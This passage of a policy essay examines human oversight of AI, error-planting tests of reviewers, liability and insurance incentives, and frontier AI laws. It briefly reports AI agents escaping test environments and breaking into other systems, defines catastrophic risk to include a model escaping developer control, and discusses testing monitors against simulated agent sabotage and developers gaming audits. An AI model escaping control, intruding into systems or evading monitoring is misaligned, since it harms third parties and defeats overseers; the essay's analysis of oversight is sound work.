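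Reviewers may dislike having to check every AI output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline results or on the kinds of answer the system tended to mark wrongly. This suggests that a recruiter might do better checking thirty doubtful CVs than a thousand, provided that somebody has worked out where the tool tends to make mistakes.

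### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, draws a more radical conclusion from similar evidence. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He first objects that people mostly cannot provide this oversight. They struggle to judge which outputs are wrong, and their changes often make decisions less accurate or less fair.

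His second objection is that an agency may win public acceptance of a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. On this argument, a nominal reviewer is worse than none, because without one the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports any proposed human oversight. The public or its representatives could then refuse the proposal. For the employer, this would mean testing its recruiters along with the tool before buying it.

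The best reply draws on *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an official who never prevents anything does not provide effective oversight, whatever her title. They also distinguish checking single outputs as they appear from systemic oversight, in which specialists review results across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Much of Green's evidence concerns the first kind. Someone reading one shortlist could hardly see the bias in Wilson's experiment, but an analyst who compared selection rates over a month could find it easily.

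This reply weakens Green's pessimism about people more than it weakens his proposal. Gaube and colleagues present a framework rather than a trial, and they accept that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. They also warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until there is evidence that oversight works, while a defender of oversight might use the algorithm in the meantime and improve the reviewing over time. For decisions as consequential as hiring or benefits, Green's approach seems safer, because a deployer already using the tool has little reason to look for proof that its reviewers fail.

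Human review also gives the affected person a chance to be heard, which error rates don't capture. A rejected applicant may have something to say that is not in her CV, and Article 22 gives some people the right to be heard for that reason. The Uber drivers complained that nobody spoke to them before they lost their work. An official who hears appeals needs the power to change a result, but she doesn't have to be better than the algorithm at judging ordinary cases.

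### Who gets the blame

Green's worry about blame comes partly from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

She developed the idea from accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators who had trusted the panel. A recruiter who confirms a thousand rankings a day could be blamed in a similar way if one turns out to be discriminatory.

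The idea combines two claims, that the person lacked control and that others blame her anyway. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how it feels to lack control. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. One group could choose from all six actions, while an AI system limited the other groups to four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

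People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so even a small choice seems to make people feel more responsible. People with one option also made the best decisions, because in the first nine emergencies the AI system never blocked the right action. They rejected their only option in 22 of 700 decisions, or about 3 per cent. Anyone who did not know how good the advice was would find that override rate suspiciously low.

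A nominal reviewer may therefore not accept the blame that Elish expects her to carry. That could be dangerous, since a reviewer who feels little responsibility has less reason to pay attention. But the drone experiment measured what participants felt about themselves, while Elish's claim is about how other people judge the reviewer.

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73 per cent when an AI system had spotted the bleed and about 50 per cent when the AI system had missed it too.

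This supports Elish only in part. In her typical case, the machine fails and the person fails to stop it, but the radiologist in that position got no more blame than one working alone. The extra blame fell on the radiologist who had disagreed with a machine that was right. Hypothetical jurors may not behave like real ones, but a reviewer who expects this reaction has a good reason to follow the machine, since she would expect much more blame for wrongly overruling it than for sharing its mistake.

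Reviewers would then be protecting themselves by rarely overriding the tool, much as employers protect themselves by keeping training certificates on file. The legal risk varies by job. Doctors can be sued personally, while an employer usually pays for a recruiter's mistakes, though the recruiter can still lose her job. An employer that wants real review would have to protect reviewers who overrule the tool for good reasons and turn out to be wrong.

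### Planting known errors

A deployer can test whether reviewers catch errors by adding deliberate errors to the cases they review. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices.

For the ranking tool, the employer could ask two experienced recruiters, who will not take part in the test, to agree on 40 invented applicants who clearly meet the requirements of a job. The employer gives these applicants low rankings and mixes them into a normal run, so that 40 of the 2,000 cases the reviewers see are known errors. The reviewers know that such tests happen but not when. A planted error counts as caught only if the applicant ends up on the interview list, because a doubtful comment that nobody acts on would not have helped a real applicant. The employer removes the invented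 applicants before sending out invitations so that they don't take interview places from real ones.

Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of the 40 errors, or 30 per cent. Because 40 is a small number, the true catch rate could be quite different. The Wilson score interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 18 to 45 per cent. The employer can fairly safely conclude that its reviewers miss more than half of errors like these, but it can't tell whether they catch a fifth or two-fifths. If it planted 160 errors and the reviewers caught 48, the interval would narrow to about 23 to 38 per cent. The employer should spread the 160 errors over 8,000 cases instead of the original 2,000 to keep them as rare as before, because people are usually better at finding things they come across often.

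Changes to the other 1,960 cases also need to be counted, because reviewers could otherwise score 100 per cent by overruling everything. If reviewers wrongly change just 1 per cent of these cases, they introduce about 20 errors while correcting 12. The tool will have made real mistakes in some of these cases, so the two outside recruiters should check a sample of the changes to see which were wrong.

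The test avoids the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the right answer is known in advance. But it covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A test with forty obviously underrated applicants can't detect a slight bias that shows up only across thousands of rankings. To find that bias, the employer needs to compare selection rates.

A deployer can inflate its score in several ways. It can plant errors that are easy to spot, such as ranking a surgeon last for a surgeon's job. It can give the invented CVs a recognisable layout, tell reviewers which week the test will run, or assign its best reviewers and give them twice the usual time. It can also decide afterwards that the errors they missed were not errors.

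The employer can also repeat the test and report only the best result. Reviewers whose true catch rate is 30 per cent have about a 12 per cent chance of catching at least 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent, in a single test. If the employer runs five tests, the chance that at least one reaches 40 per cent is about 46 per cent.

An outside tester could prevent most of this by choosing the errors from faults already found in the tool, picking the dates at random, and registering every test before it begins. The tester should also compare how long reviewers spend on each case during the test and in an ordinary month. If they spend 40 seconds during the test and three seconds the rest of the year, the catch rate measures a kind of review that applicants rarely get.

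## Does the threat of liability lead to safety spending?

Planting errors to test reviewers costs an employer money, and so does fixing the problems the test reveals. On the economic account of uncertain standards, the employer will spend this money if it expects to save more in damages. In one experiment, managers faced a version of this choice.

### What managers planned to spend

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) reports on an August 2019 online survey of American managers. The final sample was 1,245 managers in healthcare, transport and retail, all at businesses with at least 50 employees.

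Every manager read that companies were adopting AI quickly. A control group then read about bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of the law. Four other groups each read about one kind of law instead: a proposed federal act on algorithms, the plans of the agency that regulates their industry, the negligence and civil-rights law that already applied to them, or California's new privacy act. All the managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in over the next year, from none to ten or more, and divided an imaginary AI budget among six kinds of spending.

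The team's working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives the effects on the budget. Each figure in the table is the difference from the control group, and the last three columns are in percentage points of the AI budget. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| What managers read about | Processes using AI | Strategy | Staff training | Buying AI software |
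|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal act | −0.55* | +3.0* | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Plans of their industry's agency | −0.39 | +2.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Existing negligence and civil-rights law | −0.62* | +2.7 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| California privacy act | −0.44* | +0.4 | −1.7 | −1.1 |

A reminder of existing law cut the number of processes in which managers planned to use AI by nearly a fifth of the average, which was 3.4. All four texts made managers rate safety as more important. Managers reminded of existing law also planned to hire more managers. The estimated effects on training and software purchases were all negative, but none was precise enough to rule out chance.

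We can't tell from the survey whether any of this money would have made AI safer, because none of the six budget categories was testing or oversight. A manager who wanted to check a ranking tool for bias could have put the cost under strategy, research or hiring. Money for strategy could also have gone to a committee that wrote a policy without examining the tool.

The text on existing law included a warning that a company using AI to hire or fire people could face liability, but managers who read it rated bias as barely more important than the control group did. They became more concerned about safety and privacy instead.

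The experiment gives little support to Lee and colleagues' conclusion that industry-specific rules deter managers from using AI less than a general law does. The two effects differ by only 0.17 of a process, which is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. Lee and colleagues also conclude that managers responded to existing law because they were unsure how it applies. But the text reminded managers of lawsuits as well as of a vague standard, and fear of lawsuits alone could have produced the same answers.

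The team's summary, Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, acknowledges that the survey measured intentions, not behaviour. Managers took about seven minutes to complete the survey, and no money depended on their answers. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and it treated each use of AI as a manager's choice, whereas AI now often arrives as an update to software a company already uses.

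### What companies did while they waited for the EU rules

Companies have had to respond to the EU's AI Act before its main duties apply. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews conducted in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers spoke to vendors, deployers and civil society groups when the Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026.

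Some companies waited to comply. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, said the company did not know how it would eventually be audited, and wondered which steps it could postpone to spend more on innovation. Others delayed compliance on purpose because no authority could yet punish them. Some avoided high-risk uses, or described their products in ways that made the Act seem less relevant.

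Companies also spent more on legal advice. A small legal technology company said its development work now needed an extra round of compliance and legal review. Buyers also asked vendors for legal protection. Tiplu, which sells a tool that helps write medical letters, had seen tenders requiring a promise that the product "meets all legal requirements that may apply", now and in the future. Such a promise shifts risk to the vendor, much as an indemnity does, but doesn't specify what the vendor should test.

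The best example of safety work came from Empion, which makes AI for human resources. It started early, validating its systems and building testing into their design. But its head of research said documentation had always been part of good engineering there, so the company might have done much of this without the Act. She also complained that companies that took the law seriously were losing out to those that ignored it.

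A representative of an industrial engineering company described a middle course of meeting some basic requirements and then assuming that "the penalties can't be too severe", but thought this was the wrong approach. The same reasoning makes a compliance file attractive in the economic model.

Unclear duties led companies to wait, hire lawyers and sometimes change products, but 15 interviews are too few to show how common each response was. Companies that want simpler rules also have a reason to emphasise cost and confusion. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The accounts of deliberate delay are more persuasive because they make the industry look bad.

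The interviewees also disagreed about what a postponement would do. SAP, the German software company, said its teams would not relax but use the time to learn. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, feared that a delay would ease the pressure and lead to the same discussions a year later. The EU has since moved the high-risk duties for hiring tools to December 2027. If Bering is right, companies will have reduced their spending on testing after the announcement and will increase it again only shortly before the new date.

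### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Neither the survey nor the interviews show what an organisation does when its liability actually changes. The evidence from medicine is better. American doctors have long worked under a broad negligence standard, which requires a patient to show that the doctor fell short of professional standards and that this caused an injury. Some doctors also treat patients who cannot sue them.

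The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied one such case, the US military's health system. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarises their study of hospital stays, which covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013.

| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
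| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Military hospitals might be cheaper for reasons other than immunity from lawsuits, so the researchers used patients who can sue, such as family members, to measure the ordinary difference between the two kinds of hospital. Suppose, with invented figures, that treating an active-duty patient costs $10,000 at a civilian hospital and $9,000 at a military one, while treating a family member costs $10,000 and $9,500. The ordinary difference is then $500, and the other $500 of the gap for active-duty patients is the estimated effect of immunity.

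Frakes and Gruber also studied what happened when military hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. With both methods, they found that patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less care. These patients had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of more deaths, readmissions or other poor results. The published paper, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), calls the evidence on spending "suggestive".

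On this evidence, liability leads doctors to order tests that do patients little good. A deployer might respond similarly by repeatedly testing a meeting scheduler that could hardly hurt anyone. The figures may not apply to all doctors, though, since military doctors are more likely to be salaried and active-duty patients are healthier than most people.

Liability can also discourage doctors from acting. In a separate study of the same health system, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors with immunity performed about 4 per cent more caesarean sections, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*. Doctors who fear a lawsuit may avoid operating, like the managers who planned to use less AI after reading about the law.

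### Hospitals that owe less in damages

The military studies suggest that less liability saves money with little harm to patients. Zabinski and Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* is less reassuring. It examines Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Patients could still sue, but a successful claim would usually cost the doctor or hospital less.

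Zabinski and Black compared hospital records from these states with records from 26 states that did not introduce caps in those years, using 22 standard measures of preventable harm to patients. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, reports that such harm rose by an estimated 16 per cent after the caps, while malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31 per cent.

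The result is surprising because few injured patients are ever paid, yet a cut in what those few receive seems to have affected the care of many others. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed an earlier version of the study for Jotwell, notes that only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six valid claims wins nothing. At those rates, out of 600 such patients, about 12 would sue and ten would be paid.

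The evidence from the five states is uncertain because the measures come from billing records, which miss many injuries, and because something else may have changed in those states at about the same time. Most other research is less clear. Needleman describes a 2020 review of 37 studies, most of which found no statistically significant link between the risk of liability and the quality of care. He replies that preventable injuries are rare, so a small study can easily miss a real effect.

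*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) draws on more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that these caps generally reduce the amount of care without harming patients. It lists Zabinski and Black's result among the exceptions. Needleman was arguing for a higher cap in California, and a hospital association funded Courtemanche and Garuccio, so neither source is neutral.

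The evidence that liability changes how much care doctors provide is stronger than the evidence that it makes patients safer. Even the effect on testing depends on how much liability is reduced. The 22 per cent drop in testing came from removing liability completely, whereas Courtemanche and Garuccio report mixed results for caps on damages, including one study in which caps raised spending on medical imaging.

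### How liability can cause both waste and care

The economic model treated care as one amount that an organisation could raise or lower, but a hospital takes many kinds of care. It orders scans for individual patients, trains nurses to prevent infections, and checks that surgeons have left nothing inside a patient. The threat of a lawsuit could make a hospital order too many scans and still be the reason it pays for enough training.

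The two studies also differ in which patients' claims were limited. At a military hospital, active-duty patients could not sue, but family members and retirees treated there could. The hospital therefore still had a legal reason to maintain the safety systems that protected everyone, and doctors could cut back only on choices they made for individual patients, such as tests. A cap lowers what a hospital might owe to all its patients, so it weakens the legal reason to maintain those shared systems.

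This explanation is an inference from the design of the studies, and neither set of researchers tested it. But it fits Zabinski and Black's finding that safety declined gradually, as it might if hospitals slowly let good habits lapse. Relias Media's account of the research for hospital risk managers attributes the decline to clinicians relaxing once they know the consequences are limited. Neither study found an increase in deaths.

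An employer with a ranking tool faces a similar choice between kinds of care. It can require a recruiter to justify every rejection in writing, which resembles ordering another scan, or it can pay an analyst to compare selection rates each month, which protects every applicant. A vague threat of liability may lead to many written justifications and little monthly analysis, because the employer can show a court the justification when a particular applicant sues.

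### What insurance lets through

Nearly all of these doctors had insurance, so insurers usually paid successful claims. According to Engstrom, a doctor's claims record does not typically affect the premium, so careless doctors rarely face a financial penalty. A lawsuit still takes up their time, causes them stress and harms their reputation, and insurance does not compensate them for this. Managers may feel much less of these effects when an applicant they have never met sues their company.

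Some American insurers are now leaving their customers to bear AI losses. Businesses commonly buy a general liability policy, which covers claims by outsiders for injury, damaged property and certain other harms. Many insurers build these policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional forms that remove cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI.

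| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, so either of the first two forms could leave a company without cover if its chatbot falsely called a publisher a fraud. Before the launch, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' association Big “I”, reported great interest from insurers. By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to a lawyer cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In September,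 *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the exclusion had spread widely.

Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers who do mention it exclude it more often than they cover it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead explicitly writing AI cover into their policies.

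The new ISO forms probably matter less for the CV-ranking tool than for a chatbot. They define generative AI as a system trained on data that can "create content or responses". A tool that writes a summary of each CV fits that definition, but one that only produces a score might not. Employers also usually insure against discrimination claims through a separate employment practices policy, which the forms do not change. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) expects disputes over the exclusions, so some deployers may find out who bears a loss only after it happens.

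An exclusion gives a wealthy employer more reason to be careful, but the general liability exclusion makes no exception for well-tested systems, so the employer can't regain cover by testing. The insurer no longer has a reason to find out whether the tool is safe.

Insurance that depends on a test would work differently, and some specialist policies already resemble it. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, examines a model before insuring a vendor's promise about its performance. That kind of policy mainly covers failures to reach the promised accuracy, but a model can be accurate overall and still rank women too low.

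An insurer has more reason than a judge to check whether a certificate is accurate, because its own money is at stake. But checking a small customer may cost the insurer more than it is worth. If a proper test costs €20,000 and the annual premium is €5,000, the insurer will probably send a questionnaire instead. An employer with written oversight policies on file would then get a lower premium as well as some protection in court.

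### How far the medical evidence carries over

Hospitals deploy AI themselves, so the malpractice evidence applies to them fairly directly. A hospital that fears a lawsuit over a missed case of sepsis has a reason to test its sepsis model on local patients. Mistakes in hiring are harder to detect, though, because nobody can see that a rejected applicant would have done the job well, whereas a doctor can usually see that a patient has deteriorated.

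Applicants are also less likely than patients to know that something has gone wrong, so the threat of liability is weaker for employers. But the scale of the harm strengthens it, because a fault in a ranking tool can affect thousands of applicants, while a surgeon's mistake usually injures one patient. Those applicants may sue together, as more than 15,000 people have done in the Workday case. An employer facing such a claim has more reason to test the whole tool than to document each rejection.

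Doctors can judge what the law expects by looking at what other doctors do, but employers using AI have few settled practices to copy. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) examined changes in the legal standard as well as limits on damages. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio's summary of a later version of the paper, higher malpractice standards improved care in areas where it had been poor and had no detectable effect where it was already good. If deployers respond similarly, a demanding standard would help most at organisations that now do little testing.

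All of this evidence concerns doctors, hospitals and ordinary companies. A frontier AI lab has far more technical staff and may face losses too large for any insurer or court award to cover, so we can infer little about how much it would spend on safety from the size of these effects.

### A study that could settle the question

Connecticut's new employment law gives employers a legal reason to test for bias, so researchers could use it to measure spending instead of intentions. They could recruit employers in Connecticut and similar ones in other states, and collect their budgets for at least a year before the law takes effect in October 2027 and two years after.

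The budgets would need separate lines for testing, reviewers' time, legal advice and documentation. Suppose average spending on testing rises from $20,000 to $32,000 in Connecticut and from $20,000 to $27,000 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the law would be $5,000, since spending would probably have risen by $7,000 anyway. A similar rise in spending on legal advice alone would support the symbolic view. Researchers should also count the tools that employers drop, because an employer that stops using AI will stop testing it too.

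A larger testing budget might only mean that consultants had raised their prices. To check whether the spending improved safety, the researchers could run the same 1,000 invented applications through each employer's tool before and after the change, using the employer's own settings, and compare how many well-qualified women and men reached the interview list.

The comparison would work best with employers that recruit mainly in one state, because a national company may adopt a single policy for all its offices. If a vendor improves its tool to satisfy customers in Connecticut, employers elsewhere will get the improvement too and the law will seem to have had no effect, so researchers would need to record every update. They would also need to repeat the study in other states, since a recession or a scandal in Connecticut could distort the result.

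Researchers could do a quicker but cruder study of hospitals by checking whether the testing rates in the American Hospital Association's survey change in states that raise or lower their caps on malpractice damages.

Both designs measure the effect of more or less liability, but neither isolates the effect of doubt about what the law requires. To test that, a regulator could offer a random half of employers a binding written answer on whether the law covers their tool and which checks would be enough, while keeping penalties the same for everyone. If employers with an answer moved money from lawyers to testing, that would mean doubt had been holding back safety work. If they cut testing to the minimum the answer required, that would mean doubt had been making them more careful.

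## What the evidence implies for rules on frontier AI

A regulator has to decide what "enough" means before it can tell an organisation which checks are enough. For the most capable AI models, lawmakers have largely left that decision to the companies that build them.

### What carries over from ordinary deployers

Some cities and hospitals fail to test AI tools because they lack money or skilled staff. That explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which employ some of the people best able to test a model. If one of them skips a test, it probably saw no reason to run it or wanted to release the model sooner. The findings about incentives and enforcement are therefore a better guide to frontier developers than the findings about skill, although none of those studies measured how strongly such developers respond to incentives or enforcement.

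There are also few frontier developers, so a state office could inspect every large one each year, whereas New York City could never visit every employer that ranks applicants. But frontier developers have more control over the rules than the employers Edelman studied, who shaped the meaning of civil-rights law over decades as judges gradually accepted their procedures. The new frontier statutes require developers to write their own safety rules and then follow them.

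An employer whose ranking tool runs on a frontier model still depends on what the model's developer discloses. So do the vendors that build on GPT-4, which can't describe its training data. The frontier statutes won't help this employer much. California's statute requires developers to report each new model's intended uses, restrictions and catastrophic risks, but not whether the model ranks women below equally qualified men.

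### The rules in December 2026

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the first of these statutes as enacted. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

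SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and choose their own safeguards. A developer breaks the law if its framework omits a required subject, or if it makes misleading statements about the framework or fails to follow it. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company covered. A developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little, and it can weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

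New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March she signed amendments that replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended law is more specific about deadlines than about safety. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but they still set their own thresholds (New York State Senate, 2026).

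New York State has prepared more seriously for enforcement. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each, and a new office can make detailed rules and charge large developers for its running costs. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, gave its enforcer no new resources. The state office is still very small and made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

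Illinois passed a similar law in July that also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. The auditor must judge whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Since the developer writes the framework it must follow, a weak framework could pass. An earlier version of California's bill included audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

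The EU's AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is much more detailed than the American statutes, but each developer that signs it still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

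The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. A guest told Jahangir that, about three weeks later, it began asking companies how they complied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among them. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption covers such testing. California and New York are clearer on this point, since both require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

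The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. In October a federal task force warned developers to disclose incidents and remedy the harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. Few precedents define how careful a developer must be. In the economic model, this much uncertainty leads developers to take too little care, unless they expect more care to clearly improve their chances in court.

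| Rule | What it leaves open | Who decides for now |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Which abilities are dangerous and which safeguards are enough | The developer, in its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The developer, though a state office can add detail |
| Illinois's law | The same | The developer, with an auditor checking compliance from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | How much systemic risk is acceptable | The developer, though the Commission can challenge it |
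| Existing US liability law | How much care is enough and who pays | Judges, after the harm |

### A signed reason for being exempt

In New York City, an outsider who finds no hiring audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. The frontier statutes have a milder version of this problem. They set a numerical threshold for training compute, but usually only the developer knows its exact total, which must include later fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York State will publish a list of large developers that register, and a company that wrongly considers itself exempt will be missing from it.

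A legislature could require every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations to sign a statement giving its computing total, its revenue and the reason for any exemption it claims. A false statement would carry a penalty, and the regulator could check the computing total against the company's chip purchases and cloud bills. SB 53 already requires California's technology department to consider whether outsiders could verify what the law's definitions cover when it recommends changes to them.

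The cost would be trivial for companies of this size, but a similar duty could burden small deployers. If a lawyer charged €1,500 for the statement, a shop paying €300 a year for a scheduling tool would spend five times the tool's annual price to prove its exemption. A one-page form, required only for software that scores or ranks people, would avoid most of that expense.

A more serious worry is that the statement would become another defensive document, like the classification note that the IAPP recommends. To prevent this, the regulator would have to check a random sample of statements and publish its rulings.

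The computing threshold will also become outdated. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature.

### Measuring what oversight catches

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk to include cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight", but neither defines that phrase. A developer could argue that an agent's attack falls outside this part of the definition because an employee was nominally watching. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive to add a person who does nothing.

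A duty based on performance would require measuring how often oversight works. As in the planted-error test for recruiters, a tester in a frontier laboratory could slip simulated acts of sabotage into the work of the company's AI agents and count how many its monitoring software and staff stop. The law would also need a minimum score, which New York City's hiring law lacks.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that a developer who knows the auditors' questions can pass by changing the model's answers to them, without fixing the underlying flaw. Secret test cases that change each time would make this harder, but they would also make it harder for a developer to challenge an unfair result.

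A minimum score also goes out of date quickly. A monitoring system that stops 90 per cent of sabotage attempts by this year's agents may stop far fewer by next year's. The statute could therefore require testing and let a regulator set the minimum score in a rule that expires after a year. New York's office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the Act mentions only extra reporting and publication duties, so a court might decide that the office lacks the authority to set a minimum score.

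Small deployers would need help with the test. A clinic can't invent hundreds of realistic cases, but a regulator or a group of hospitals could maintain a set for clinics to use. The clinic would still have to spend staff time on the test, so it makes sense to require one only for tools that can do serious harm.

### Safe harbours for paperwork and for results

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill separate from the similarly named law passed in July, offers developers a safe harbour that depends largely on publishing documents. A developer whose model helped someone kill 100 people with a biological weapon would not be liable if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on its tests. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of subjects such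 as testing and safeguards, and the bill sets no minimum standard for either. The developer would not need either document if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

In the worked example on liability, an employer facing wide legal uncertainty stopped taking care once a file halved its chance of having to pay damages. This bill would remove liability for anything short of recklessness. A developer would still worry about its reputation, but the threat of damages would give it little reason to do more than follow its own protocol.

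A better safe harbour would protect only developers whose safeguards had passed a recent outside test. But testers can miss dangers that nobody has imagined, and full immunity would leave victims of those dangers without compensation. A smaller legal benefit for passing would preserve more of developers' incentive to be careful. For example, courts could presume negligence when a developer had failed the test or never taken it, and require victims to prove negligence when it had passed.

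Developers also need a reason to look for faults. Krawiec's proposal to protect some internal findings could help, provided the protection ends if the company finds a fault and does nothing about it.

### Payment without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a protocol or certificate can't reduce what a developer owes. Burnat and Davidson include a version of this in the model that produced proxy compliance. They add an "outcome-linked" payment, which the vendor owes whenever harm occurs, whether or not anyone finds evidence of poor practice. If L is the expected payment per unit of harm, the vendor's mitigation in their model becomes

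e = (λF(H + Δ) + L) / k

up to the point where no risk is left. As before, λF stands for ordinary penalties, H for openness and monitoring, Δ for independent auditing and k for the cost of mitigation. In their numerical example, with no independent auditing, harm disappears once L reaches about 0.42. A vendor that expected to pay 42 per cent of any harm would therefore prevent all of it, even if its customers could not easily leave.

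This assumes that victims can identify what harmed them, which rejected job applicants usually can't. A frontier disaster would probably be much easier to notice, but the developer might be unable to pay for it. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $100 million to cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected losses would fall by only $50 million, and it would not spend the money.

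Strict liability is therefore more useful for losses that a developer can cover, such as the damage when its agent breaks into another company's systems during a test. Preventing larger disasters depends more on rules that apply before the harm occurs. Imposing strict liability on small deployers would also be risky, because a clinic without insurance for AI losses might give up a diagnostic tool that helps most of its patients.

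### Dividing the loss between developer and deployer

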